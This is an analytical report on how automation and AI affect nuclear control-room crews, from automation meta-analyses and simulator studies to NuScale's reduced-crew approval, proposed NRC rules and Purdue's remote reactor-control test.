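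DOA in their title stands for degree of automation, meaning how much of a task a machine takes over. The 2014 analysis divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a nuclear plant, an alarm system covers the first stage and a monitor that identifies a faulty pump covers the second. A system that recommends closing a valve covers the third, and one that closes it covers the fourth. The degree of automation rises when a machine covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

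Every experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by results, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is in its simplest form

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The measure runs from +1, when every increase in automation goes with a better result, to −1, when every increase goes with a worse one. For workload, a negative value means people found the task less demanding. The averages were as follows.

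| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

Situation awareness is knowing what state the plant is in, what that means and what will happen next. The p value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if the degree of automation made no difference.

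The first result is solid. The second and third are weaker, and the findings on situation awareness were mixed, with five experiments showing a loss, four no effect and two a gain. The analysts also had to work with ranks, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. Tau therefore measures how consistently performance got worse, and a tau of −0.34 doesn't mean that performance fell by a third.

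The clearest loss appeared when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it broke down. The analysts suggest that people who choose their own actions understand the situation better, so they are more prepared to take over.

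This would be a useful rule for plant owners. It implies that the document assistants and fault monitors now spreading through American plants are on the safer side of the boundary, and that an AI system that recommends the next step in a procedure is not. The boundary is plausible, but the evidence for its exact position is thin. The figure of −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, both run by members of the team behind the meta-analysis. The other four did not measure performance after a breakdown.

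The kind of failure also matters. The second row of the table covers complete breakdowns, which are obvious and left people to do the task by hand. A wrong answer that looks right, the typical failure of a language model, is harder to deal with. The meta-analysis counted cases in which people followed bad advice as losses of situation awareness, so they are part of the weaker third result. Bainbridge thought automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a system that gets worse gradually hides the need to intervene.

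The lumberjack effect also does not show that plants should automate less, because a reliable system can more than make up for the crew's lost skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew working by hand mishandles a task once in 100 attempts. An automatic system gets it wrong once in 1,000, and the crew, now out of practice, catches only half of those errors. The task then goes wrong once in 2,000 attempts, one-twentieth as often as when the crew did it by hand. If the system were wrong once in 50 attempts, the task would go wrong once in 100, the same rate as by hand. The case for automating therefore depends on the system's failure rate, which nobody can yet estimate reliably for learned software.

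### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. One experiment used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and only three used experts (pilots, air traffic controllers or operators of unmanned aircraft). None of these groups had spent years learning to run a reactor, so the results may not hold for people who have.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. Skraaning works at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), which runs the Halden laboratory. According to IFE, researchers there observe professional crews in three full-scope simulators, one of which models an imagined plant with 12 small reactors. Automation experiments at the laboratory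 go back to 1997. Jamieson and Skraaning had reviewed some of this work in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a slide deck subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment".

In the 2020 experiment, crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure system with one manual setting and three increasingly automated ones. During the test a valve failed to close, much as the relief valve had at Three Mile Island. Each crew worked under several conditions, and eight crews took part in each arrangement of the experiment. The researchers measured how the crews handled the fault and how aware they were of the situation, and asked them how far out of the loop they had felt.

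The degree of automation made no significant difference to how crews handled the valve fault, although the lumberjack effect predicts that crews with the most automation would handle it worst. On the researchers' measure, situation awareness improved as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

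Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most important is that the experiment didn't test the lumberjack effect, which is about how people perform when their automation fails. In this experiment the valve failed, but the procedure system kept working. Good software should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the result doesn't show how the crew would have coped if the software had left out a step or reported the valve as shut.

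They also objected to the measure of situation awareness. The researchers had asked operators which readings mattered most in the current state of the plant, whereas a standard test would ask what the readings were. The crew at Three Mile Island would no doubt have rated the relief valve as important, but they wrongly believed it was shut.

The third objection is that the crews' own answers about feeling out of the loop followed the pattern that the lumberjack effect predicts, and the trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because the crews' performance had not suffered. Self-reports are weak evidence, but these came from licensed operators and addressed the question directly.

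The fourth objection is that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. As a rough guide, suppose eight crews each work under two conditions, and the true difference between the conditions is half the standard deviation of the crews' differences (a measure of how much those differences vary from crew to crew). A standard statistical test would detect that difference only about a quarter of the time. The small sample could explain why performance did not change, but not why situation awareness rose.

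Finally, the experiment did not measure performance in routine work, so it could test only half of the supposed trade-off. It was not planned as a test of the lumberjack effect.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point, objected that their critics had misrepresented them, and did not soften their conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about method. In an earlier exchange with another researcher, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They therefore prefer to study complex workplaces directly and develop design principles from what they find, rather than derive predictions from laboratory experiments.

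One of the Halden results in their slides shows why this appeals to them. The effect of a handheld device on how well crew members understood the process depended on their role. An experiment on students working alone in a laboratory could not have found this, because there would have been no crew roles to compare.

For control rooms, the evidence so far slightly favours Wickens and colleagues. A plant owner considering AI needs to know what happens when it is wrong. The laboratory experiments tested this, unlike the nuclear experiment, and on the whole they found harm. Jamieson and Skraaning have better evidence on the narrower question of how crews perform when the software works. Licensed crews with more automation handled a plant fault about as well as crews with less. Their criticism of the laboratory studies is also fair, because experiments on students can't show how much of the harm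 would remain after years of training.

A better test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give licensed crews the same stuck valve and a procedure system that reports it as closed, and run the test at two or more degrees of automation. They would record how long each crew took to find the leak, and ask the operators during the run what position they thought the valve was in.

### AI support in simulated control rooms

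Research on AI in simulated control rooms has not yet provided such a test. Many studies use students or other novices, presumably because licensed operators are scarce and expensive. To find out how well novices can stand in for experts, the NRC ran three large experiments on common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. That was sensible, but novices who are good substitutes for operators in reading a gauge may not be in deciding whether to overrule a computer.

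The two AI prototypes that come closest to supporting a crew through a procedure are both from Tsinghua University in Beijing. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns a written instruction into clicks on the control-room screens. The software has a map of every button and display, and of the menu route to each. When told to check that a certain pressure is 13.86 megapascals, it opens the right screens in order and finds the value.

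Six graduate students in nuclear science did 29 such checks by hand in a full-scope simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. Xiao and colleagues offered a bonus for the fastest, meant to create the kind of pressure operators feel in an emergency. The software was faster in every scenario. No licensed operators took part, and the researchers do not report giving the software a wrong map or making it return a wrong value. The experiment therefore shows that a program can click through menus faster than a student, but not whether an operator would notice if it opened the wrong screen.

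Two of the students' errors occurred in checking the same pressure, which is displayed as 7018684.0 pascals. Other pressures in the same auxiliary system are displayed in kilopascals or megapascals. Nobody established that the units caused the errors, but a clearer display might have prevented them without any AI.

The second prototype, described in *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), combines the screen map with several other programs. One diagnoses what has gone wrong in the plant, one simulates the operator's thinking to predict delays and confusion, and a language model estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake. A "safety gate" combines these estimates. If the risk is low, the system may help the operator move between screens. If the risk is high, the system can only make suggestions, and the operator has to approve any action.

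Xiao and colleagues' results do not really support their conclusion that the system can restrain unsafe recommendations while leaving the decision to people. The participants were again graduate students, but the paper describes the experiment as having three of them and later discusses results from six. Six people working for 20 to 40 minutes each could have produced the three hours of data reported, but three could not. The sessions also closely resemble those in the AutoGraph study, including the bonus for speed, so the two papers may share data.

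The team mainly tested whether the system could predict how long tasks would take and how demanding people would find them. Its estimates matched what the students did and reported. The paper does not describe anyone receiving a recommendation, right or wrong, and deciding whether to follow it. So although the safety gate relies on human approval, the experiment did not test whether a person would refuse a bad suggestion.

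The system is also slow. Its language model takes up to 150 seconds to assess a complex situation. That may be fast enough for an orderly shutdown, but in the first minutes of an accident the plant could change before the assessment arrives.

Xingyu Xiao, the first author of both papers, also worked on *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how much operators know about the state of the plant. The study drew on 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants and on simulator trials at different levels of automation. Its neural network predicts an operator's score on a situation awareness questionnaire from factors such as training and stress, with an average error of about 14 per cent. The model doesn't advise operators, so the study doesn't test how they respond to wrong advice. The questionnaire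 asks people to rate their own awareness, and someone whom the automation has misled may feel well informed. A monitor trained on such ratings could miss the operators who most need a warning.

Other experiments have varied how much help people get without varying whether it is correct. In Hall, Boring and colleagues' *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, 27 people started up a simplified simulated plant and dealt with a loss of feedwater. The procedures differed in how far they were digitised. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a new facility for studying how far to automate advanced reactors, and gives economics as the reason to automate them further.

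Software can mislead people in real control rooms even without AI. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 events at Chinese plants between 2021 and 2025. About 43 per cent involved a flaw in the interface, such as a confusing label or layout. The odds that staff had departed from the procedure were 2.35 times as high in events with such a flaw as in events without one. The sample is small and includes only events serious enough to report, so the association may not be causal. An AI system that relies on the same labels could make the same mistake, and an operator who relied on it would have one less reason to look at the screen.

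Bainbridge expected that even when a computer's advice was right, operators who followed it would react more slowly than those who worked out the steps themselves, and would get no practice in thinking. Some researchers believe the answer is transparency. Slides published by NASA suggest that operators cope better with failures if they can see what the automation is doing. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from better displays, though it included too few experiments to rule one out. A display of what the software is doing should help operators who are looking at it, but people tend to stop looking at systems that have been right for months.

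### Evidence that skills fade

The experiments in the meta-analysis could measure how people cope when automation fails, but they were too short to show how years of using it affect a person's skill. The best-known recent evidence on that comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the clinics introduced it, doctors did some examinations with it and some without.

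The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics had the software and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study covered 1,443 patients, so a fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggested that doctors who get used to having the software become less attentive without it.

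The study was observational, however. It compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed too. Critics have pointed out that the clinics were doing far more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas whatever equipment they use. The patients may also have differed. Each period lasted only about three months, which seems a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have lost the habit of searching carefully, which would be easier to restore.

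The finding applies best to work in which an operator looks for small signs of trouble, such as scanning displays or walking round a turbine building. A fault monitor flags possible problems in a pump much as the colonoscopy software flags possible adenomas, and an operator who expects an alert may look less carefully. The finding applies less well to emergencies. Doctors find adenomas in about a quarter of their patients, while a reactor operator may go years without a serious fault, with or without AI. Operators keep up their emergency skills mainly on simulators, and AI in the plant need not reduce that training. They also work in crews, so a colleague may notice what one person misses.

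The comparison also shows how hard it would be for a plant to detect a loss of skill. The clinics could measure one because they examined hundreds of patients and knew how often doctors ought to find something, whereas no crew sees hundreds of real faults. To find out whether an AI assistant was making operators worse, a plant owner would have to test them in the simulator without it, using the same kinds of fault each time, and would need results from before the assistant was installed. Plants that installed one this year without first running such tests can no longer make a before-and-after comparison with the same crews.

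## Small reactors run by fewer operators

Automation can change how many operators a plant needs as well as what they do. In the United States the law sets the minimum crew, so a company that wants a smaller one has to justify it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NuScale Power, which designs small reactors in Oregon, did so in 2021, when the NRC accepted its plan to run up to 12 reactors with three licensed operators. NuScale's case did not involve AI, but it shows what evidence the NRC wanted before accepting a smaller crew.

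### The minimum crew

The NRC regulation 10 CFR 50.54(m), a condition of every power reactor's operating licence, sets how many licensed operators must be on site and in the control room. Whenever a reactor contains fuel, a senior operator responsible for the whole plant must be on site, and a licensed operator must be at that reactor's controls. A senior operator with no other duties must supervise any work that moves the fuel.

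The rule covers only sites with up to three reactors and control rooms that run up to two. It makes no allowance for a reactor's size or for how much its safety depends on the crew, so even a reactor that supplies a small town needs somebody at the controls.

NuScale's design does not fit this rule. Each of its reactors, which the company calls modules, would produce 50 megawatts of electricity in the first version the NRC reviewed. Twelve would produce 600 megawatts, less than many single reactors, but the rule would require up to 12 licensed operators at the controls. NRC staff had recognised this problem with small reactors by July 2011. They recommended exemptions until the agency could write a new rule.

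### From six operators to three

In September 2015, NuScale proposed a crew of six licensed operators for 12 reactor modules. The company tested this crew on a simulator in 2016, and the NRC accepted it in its design review. NuScale then tested three-person crews in May 2019, and on 11 June 2020 it asked the NRC to approve a minimum crew of two senior operators and one reactor operator. The NRC agreed on 26 May 2021, five years and eight months after the first proposal.

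The main justification was the design of the plant. NuScale's modules have passive safety systems, which cool the reactor by natural processes such as gravity and convection instead of pumps. The NRC's *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021), a staff paper for the agency's commissioners, explains that automatic actions would keep each module safe for at least 72 hours without an operator, even if some equipment failed. This holds for all design-basis events, the accidents and upsets that a plant must be able to withstand. For rarer accidents, where several safety systems fail, the analysis identified only two important operator actions. Neither is urgent, and one person can do either from the control room.

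A person could therefore intervene in time in the accidents that NuScale analysed, mostly because the plant would not need anyone to intervene quickly. Most of the emergency work that would have needed 12 people is no longer there, so this is not a claim that three people can do the work of 12.

The approval has limits. It allows a future plant owner to use NuScale's plan as the technical basis for requesting an exemption, according to the NRC evaluation printed in NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021). The owner would have to show that the finished plant still

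- needs no operator action in any design-basis event;
- has only two important human actions, which are easy to recognise and which one operator can do from the control room;
- has displays that monitor the safety functions and link directly to the right procedures; and
- trains its operators in the relevant engineering and in limiting damage to the core.

These conditions matter because the design was still changing. NuScale was already planning 60-megawatt modules, and NRC staff recognised that a more powerful module might need operator actions that the smaller one did not. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the staffing plan among the supporting documents for a later version of the plant. The human factors design for that version was not yet complete when the NRC reviewed its control room.

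The figure of three also excludes some of the staff on shift. The tests assumed that four non-licensed operators would be on duty, that other staff would direct refuelling, and that the control room crew would not have to fight fires.

### Six runs on a simulator

NuScale ran its three-person tests over five days on a simulator in Corvallis, Oregon. Two crews worked through the same three scenarios. In the first, one module would suffer core damage whatever the crew did. The second combined a severe accident on one module with further problems on another. In the third, a single event affected every module, and the crew had to follow procedures to shut them down by hand. The tests included automation failures, but NuScale treats the details as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how obvious the failures were.

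To pass, a crew had to complete certain tasks within set times and carry out any important human action within a set percentage of the time available. NuScale Power blacked out the percentage in the public version of its *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020).

Both crews passed all three scenarios. The only unfinished task was an administrative one with no deadline, which operators put aside to deal with a problem on one of the modules. Operators rated their workload on a NASA scale from 0 to 100, and the average ranged from 10 to 28 depending on the post. The highest single rating was 80, which a supervisor gave for frustration in the scenario where nobody could save the core. The average score on questions testing situation awareness was 97 per cent.

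The NRC watched recordings of the runs and sent NuScale 15 questions. It found that only three of the 20 events in the scenarios had come up in the crews' training. It also asked why all three operators had been in the control room from the start, since the plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on site. NuScale replied that the other two would have plenty of time, and the NRC agreed that they could manage the two important actions without the third operator.

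Six passes in six runs say little about how often a crew would fail. If the runs were independent, a crew with a 39 per cent chance of failing each one would still pass all six about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

The runs were also not fully independent, because each crew did three of them. No NuScale plant existed, so the company could not compare the simulator with a real plant. The tests are reasonable evidence that three people would not be overwhelmed, but they cannot show that a crew would almost never fail. NuScale did not need to show that, because the plant's safety did not depend on it.

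### Doing without the technical advisor

The six-person crew had included a shift technical advisor. The NRC created this post after Three Mile Island and required every plant to have an advisor on duty by 1 January 1980. The advisor needed a technical degree or its equivalent and training in how the plant behaves in accidents. The job was to advise the shift supervisor without operating the controls.

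The NRC at first expected to drop the post once operators' training and control rooms had improved. Both improved, but the Commission decided the advisor was worth keeping. From 1985 it allowed a suitably qualified senior operator to also serve as the advisor. According to the NRC, every operating power reactor in the country still had an advisor on shift in 2021.

NuScale reviewed the advisor's job and listed 27 tasks. Seventeen were oversight tasks that the control room supervisor already shared, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were administrative. The company gave the tasks to the supervisor, who would also be the shift manager, and said the second senior operator could check the work.

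The advisor's purpose was to check the plant's condition independently, so the 17 shared tasks are not a good argument for removing the position. The crew at Three Mile Island needed someone to question their belief that the relief valve was shut. NuScale's second senior operator might fill that role, but would also be working at the panels and would have much the same training as the supervisor.

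The NRC had better reasons for agreeing. At older plants, the advisor has to check instruments around the control room to see whether critical safety functions, such as cooling the core, are still being maintained. NuScale's software monitors these functions continuously and directs operators to the relevant procedure. Operators can compare its readings with a separate safety display, which has two independent sets of sensors and panels for each module. If the procedures don't cover a problem, the crew has time to call an engineer. NRC staff accepted that nobody on shift would need a technical degree, but said better operator training alone would not have justified this.

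The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2021), a panel of experts that advises the NRC, also supported the plan. But in its letter *NuScale Topical Report*, it called the change "a major departure" from decades of regulation and said it could set a strong precedent. It recommended adding independent engineering expertise to the crew while the first plant started up, until operators had experience running several modules. One member, Dennis Bley, attached a paper on the value of an independent advisor.

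That recommendation would have created something like a hold point by requiring the plant to gain experience before it ran with the minimum crew. The NRC gave its approval five days later and did not include the recommendation in its conditions.

The committee also warned that operators might become over-confident in the computerised controls. It wanted training to include confusing partial failures of the interface as well as complete failures, which are easy to notice.

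### What AI would add to the proof

NuScale's case for a smaller crew relied on passive cooling, simple operation and automation. The software compares readings with conditions set by engineers and brings up prewritten procedures. If another company replaced it with a learned system that diagnosed faults and recommended actions, the crew might be the same size, but the company would have more to prove.

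NuScale showed that its plant would stay safe for 72 hours if operators did nothing, but this does not rule out danger from a wrong action. For example, bad advice from an AI system could lead a crew to cut back emergency cooling, the same mistake operators made at Three Mile Island.

The owner could respond by showing that nothing operators can do from the control room would defeat the passive systems. Engineers could check this by examining the valves, wiring and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions). Otherwise, the owner would need evidence that operators would recognise and reject bad advice. Neither NuScale's tests nor the published experiments with AI support in simulated control rooms provide that evidence.

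If the safety case relied on the crew and the AI together, six simulator runs would be far too few. It would take about 300 independent runs without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the crew and the AI together failed less than 1 per cent of the time. The AI would have to give wrong advice in some of those runs, and the owner would need to decide which kinds to test.

Software updates would make this harder. NuScale changed its simulator between two rounds of tests, and NRC staff could read a description of the changes. Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour in ways that nobody has described, so the owner might have to repeat many of the tests.

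A company could avoid most of this by using AI only for extra advice and keeping the original displays, alarms and procedures. But then the AI would not justify a smaller crew, because the case for three operators would be just as strong without it.

### Part 53 and the lighter licence

NuScale had to ask for an exception because the existing rule was written for large reactors. Part 53, the NRC's separate set of regulations for new commercial plants, covers many kinds of reactor. Under the version the agency proposed in 2024, applicants explain how they intend to run the plant and which functions they will give to people and to machines, then submit a staffing plan.

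The proposal included a lighter form of operator licence for "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", plants that can deal with accidents without human action. At existing plants, the NRC licenses each operator individually. The new plants would instead have "generally licensed reactor operators", covered by a general licence that applies to everyone who meets the conditions in a regulation. The controls and displays at these plants would still have to give operators certain capabilities.

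The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2024), draft guidance for the agency's reviewers, would tailor each review to the plant. Reviewers would first find out what people do there and then choose which parts of the design to examine. If safety depended little on operators, the review might focus on the analysis supporting their limited role.

This is a sensible way to spend reviewers' time, but it makes that analysis very important. If the analysis missed an accident in which somebody had to act, the plant might have only a few operators, and the NRC would not have licensed them individually. The applicant should therefore have to look hard for such accidents, including ones that operators make worse.

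Under the proposal, control rooms would also have to show directly whether safety equipment was in a condition to do its job. This was a lesson from Three Mile Island, where a valve light had not done so.

The 2024 text of Part 53 was a proposal and may have changed before adoption, so it is not a reliable guide to what the rule now requires. The older crew rule may also change under the executive order of May 2025.

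### The operator's new job

Morrow and Hughes Green, human factors psychologists at the NRC, argue in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear* (2026) that automation and passive safety "fundamentally redefine what it means to 'operate' a nuclear plant". They think the new designs could have larger safety margins and run more flexibly.

In another passage from their article, posted on a forum for nuclear workers, a user called Marlin (2026) explains that operators have traditionally gained expertise by working analogue controls, reading local instruments, and noticing cues such as sounds and vibrations. Operators of advanced reactors will instead supervise automated systems through screens. They may do little by hand during normal operation, and will mostly monitor the plant, diagnose problems and deal with exceptions.

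NuScale's plant would still have non-licensed operators outside the control room, who might notice an odd noise. The company included managing them in the control room crew's workload but did not test how well these operators did their own jobs.

The tests also did not examine what happens when operators have too little to do. One post had an average workload of 10 out of 100 in scenarios that NuScale had designed to be demanding, and an ordinary night shift would presumably be much quieter. The tests could show whether a crew was overloaded for a few hours, but not whether it would still be paying attention after a year in which almost nothing went wrong. Psychological research on monitoring suggests that inattention is a greater danger than overload.

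### Where the guidance assumes a person

The NRC also had the Southwest Research Institute look for places where the agency's guidance might conflict with the use of AI, and issued the final report in October 2024. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the researchers found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides, which give detailed advice on meeting the regulations. The largest of the eight categories of gaps was periodic testing and monitoring, where the guides often assume that a person does the work.

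The study left open whether operators should train only on the controls they would still use if AI took over part of their job, and whether AI systems would need a switch for handing control back in special circumstances. These questions should be considered together, because a handover switch is only useful if operators have practised with the controls it gives them.

The researchers also found a difficulty in radiation protection. A language model could keep track of regulations, recommend actions and write reports, but the guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks. This reflects the NRC's own requirements, so rewriting the guides would not be enough to let AI do those tasks alone. AI could prepare the work for a qualified person to approve, though this carries the usual risk of automation bias.

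Most NRC requirements specify what must be done, but not who must do it. Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, said the study had found the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The minimum-crew rule is much less flexible, because it requires a minimum number of licensed people. The plant owner would need an exemption to go below that number, however much work an AI system did.

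The institute suggested writing new general guides on AI instead of amending the old ones one at a time, and the NRC set out plans for a working group to take up that suggestion. The institute also wanted AI systems to detect when incoming data differed greatly from their training data, and to stop errors from spreading.

### How small should a crew be?

NuScale Power argues that crew sizes should depend on the design of the plant rather than on rules made for large reactors. It says that if a plant needs only a few important actions, and one person can easily recognise and perform them, more operators would not make success more likely. The company has a point, because a rule that requires an operator for every reactor penalises a design that divides its fuel among small modules, even if those modules are easier to cool.

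A small crew also costs less. A post that must be filled at all times needs 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A plant with three operators on duty instead of 12 would need about 38 fewer full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and training.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) accepts that new reactors could be safe and reliable, and it supports the proposed Part 53. The society, a professional body with more than 3,400 members, wants regulations for small reactors, including the planned Part 57 for microreactors, to specifically address minimal staffing, greater use of automation and AI, and remote supervision of several reactors. It also wants careful tests of whether operators can use and oversee AI effectively. Its own standard for testing people and AI together was still a draft in January 2026.

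The society points out that even a plant that can run itself would need people to diagnose problems and manage a safe shutdown after events its designers had not foreseen. This is the best argument against making crews as small as possible. NuScale's claim that extra operators would not help applies to the accidents it analysed, but an extra person is most likely to be useful in an accident it did not analyse.

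The NRC would reply that the crew has time to call for help. That is convincing as long as the passive systems also work in an unexpected accident. Their reliability will depend partly on inspection and maintenance, which the society expects to become more important for small reactors. A plant owner who cuts the control room crew because of passive cooling therefore has a strong reason to keep the staff who inspect and maintain the cooling system.

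## Reactors controlled remotely or without an operator

NuScale's three operators would still work in a control room at the plant. With microreactors, which would produce a few megawatts each, one crew in a distant control centre might look after several sites, or a reactor might run with nobody watching it and alert a person when one was needed. In July 2026, researchers announced that a computer in Idaho had adjusted the power of a working reactor in Indiana. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) calls this a first for the United States.

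### The Purdue test

The reactor, PUR-1, is underground on Purdue University's campus and is used for teaching and research. Purdue's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares its output to the power used by ten microwave ovens. POWER Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets 'Unprecedented' NRC License* describes it as a 12-kilowatt reactor that runs at 1 kilowatt. A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, which is 250,000 times 12 kilowatts.

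A test linked a research reactor in Indiana to computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud centre in Virginia, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). Software calculated how an auxiliary control rod should move and sent the instructions to Indiana. The system smoothed out small fluctuations and kept the power steady, and nobody on site moved a control rod by hand. The laboratory does not say how long this lasted or how far the power changed.

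*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the same auxiliary rod, a sealed plastic container of indium foils that a motor moves up and down in the reactor pool. It has its own controller and is separate from the reactor's three control rods. Data leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, and commands from outside go only to the test equipment. If the July test used this arrangement, the computer in Idaho could not move the control rods or interfere with the protection system.

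The protection system could override the experiment at any time. *Designing a Digital Control System* (Ray, 2016) lists the basic criteria for PUR-1's present controls, including full insertion of the rods within one second of a shutdown signal. An operator could also counteract the auxiliary rod, and one did so to keep the reactor steady when Theos and colleagues measured the rod's effect.

A licensed operator should have been at the console in Indiana while the commands came from Idaho, although Idaho National Laboratory does not say who was on site. An NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.54, requires a licensed operator at the controls of any running reactor, including a research reactor. It allows other equipment that can affect the reactor's power to be operated only with that operator's knowledge and consent.

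The laboratory mentions no new licence for the test. It says the approach fits NRC requirements because the system worked alongside the reactor's safety controls and did not replace them. Section 50.59 covers experiments as well as changes to a plant, so Purdue may have been able to approve the test on its own.

The digital controls that made the test possible took much longer. Work on them began in 2012, and Purdue applied for a licence amendment in February 2017. It hoped for a decision by 11 August that year, but the NRC gave its approval almost 20 months after that date, on 1 April 2019. *Digital Control System Purdue University*, by the supplier Curtiss-Wright, says the team had copied the design of the 1962 controls to make approval simpler. The remote test came 14 years after the upgrade began, though researchers were not working towards it for all of that time.

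### Was machine learning in control?

The researchers started with an ordinary digital control loop, which measures the difference between actual and intended power and moves the rod to reduce it. They then added reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Idaho National Laboratory says this made the loop "further autonomous" and that the model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics.

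Machine learning was apparently in the loop during the second stage, but it is unclear whether the learned model chose each movement of the real rod. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the model as simulating the reactor, which is different from controlling it. The ordinary loop had already adjusted the power remotely, and the laboratory gives no comparison between the two stages, so the announcement does not show what learning added.

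Chatzidakis (2026), PUR-1's associate director, describes a more explicit arrangement in slides on a related project. Fixed rules limit which actions the software can consider, and a learned model forecasts the result of each one. The software then rules out any action forecast to break a safety limit and chooses the highest-scoring one from the rest. Chatzidakis warns that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit how well such models perform.

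### How hard a rod can push

The effect of a wrong command depends on how strongly the rod affects the chain reaction. Most neutrons appear when an atom splits, but a few come later from the decay of the fragments. In Theos and colleagues' model of PUR-1, these delayed neutrons make up about 0.75 per cent of the total, and the model's figures imply an average delay of about 11 seconds. As long as the chain reaction depends on the delayed neutrons, power changes slowly enough to control.

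Engineers relate a rod's effect to the speed of the change with the in-hour equation:

ρ = l/T + Σ βᵢ/(1 + λᵢT)

Here ρ is the reactivity, and T is the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7. The neutrons that appear immediately have an average lifetime l. The delayed neutrons fall into six groups, and group i has a share βᵢ of all neutrons and a decay rate λᵢ.

With the values from Theos and colleagues, adding reactivity equal to a tenth of the delayed share would eventually make power double about every 55 seconds, and adding half would make it double about every three seconds. Above the full share, the reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply many times within a second. These figures ignore the heating of the fuel, which normally slows the reaction.

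A person might have time to respond in the first case but not in the others. Theos and colleagues say the auxiliary rod makes only small changes in reactivity, and one of their control programs also limits power, reactivity and the rate of change. A learned controller could therefore perform badly at PUR-1 without doing harm. This makes the reactor a good place to experiment, but success there is weak evidence for letting such a controller move the main rods of a power reactor.

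### What a small reactor cannot show

The test does show that slow, routine adjustments are possible from a distance. Theos and colleagues found that encrypting and sending up to 2,000 signals took about 390 milliseconds on average, well within the reactor's one-second control cycle.

PUR-1 produces too little heat to show much about cooling. Immediately after shutdown, a reactor still produces roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the heat it produced while running. For a 12-kilowatt reactor like PUR-1, that is less than an electric kettle uses, while for a 3,000-megawatt reactor it is about 200 megawatts. In one five-hour experiment, the water near the top of PUR-1's pool warmed by only about 1°C. PUR-1 therefore cannot test whether a remote crew would avoid the mistake operators made at Three Mile Island.

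The announcement also describes only steady operation, with no startup or equipment fault. The computer model of PUR-1 differed from the measured power by an average of 9.2 per cent over a full cycle of raising and lowering power. Theos and colleagues warn that models trained on past or simulated data become unreliable in conditions the data did not cover. They also had trouble with the sensor that tracked the auxiliary rod, because its ultrasound sometimes bounced off nearby objects. An operator in Idaho who saw a strange reading could not look at the rod to check it, as someone standing by the pool could.

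Much of the work on larger reactors is still design and simulation. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022), from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a layered controller that would keep a 320-megawatt reactor within its limits during routine power changes. *GURU* (2026) describes a simulated controller that uses a simplified physics model only within a certified range, with a separate physics check before any command reaches the equipment.

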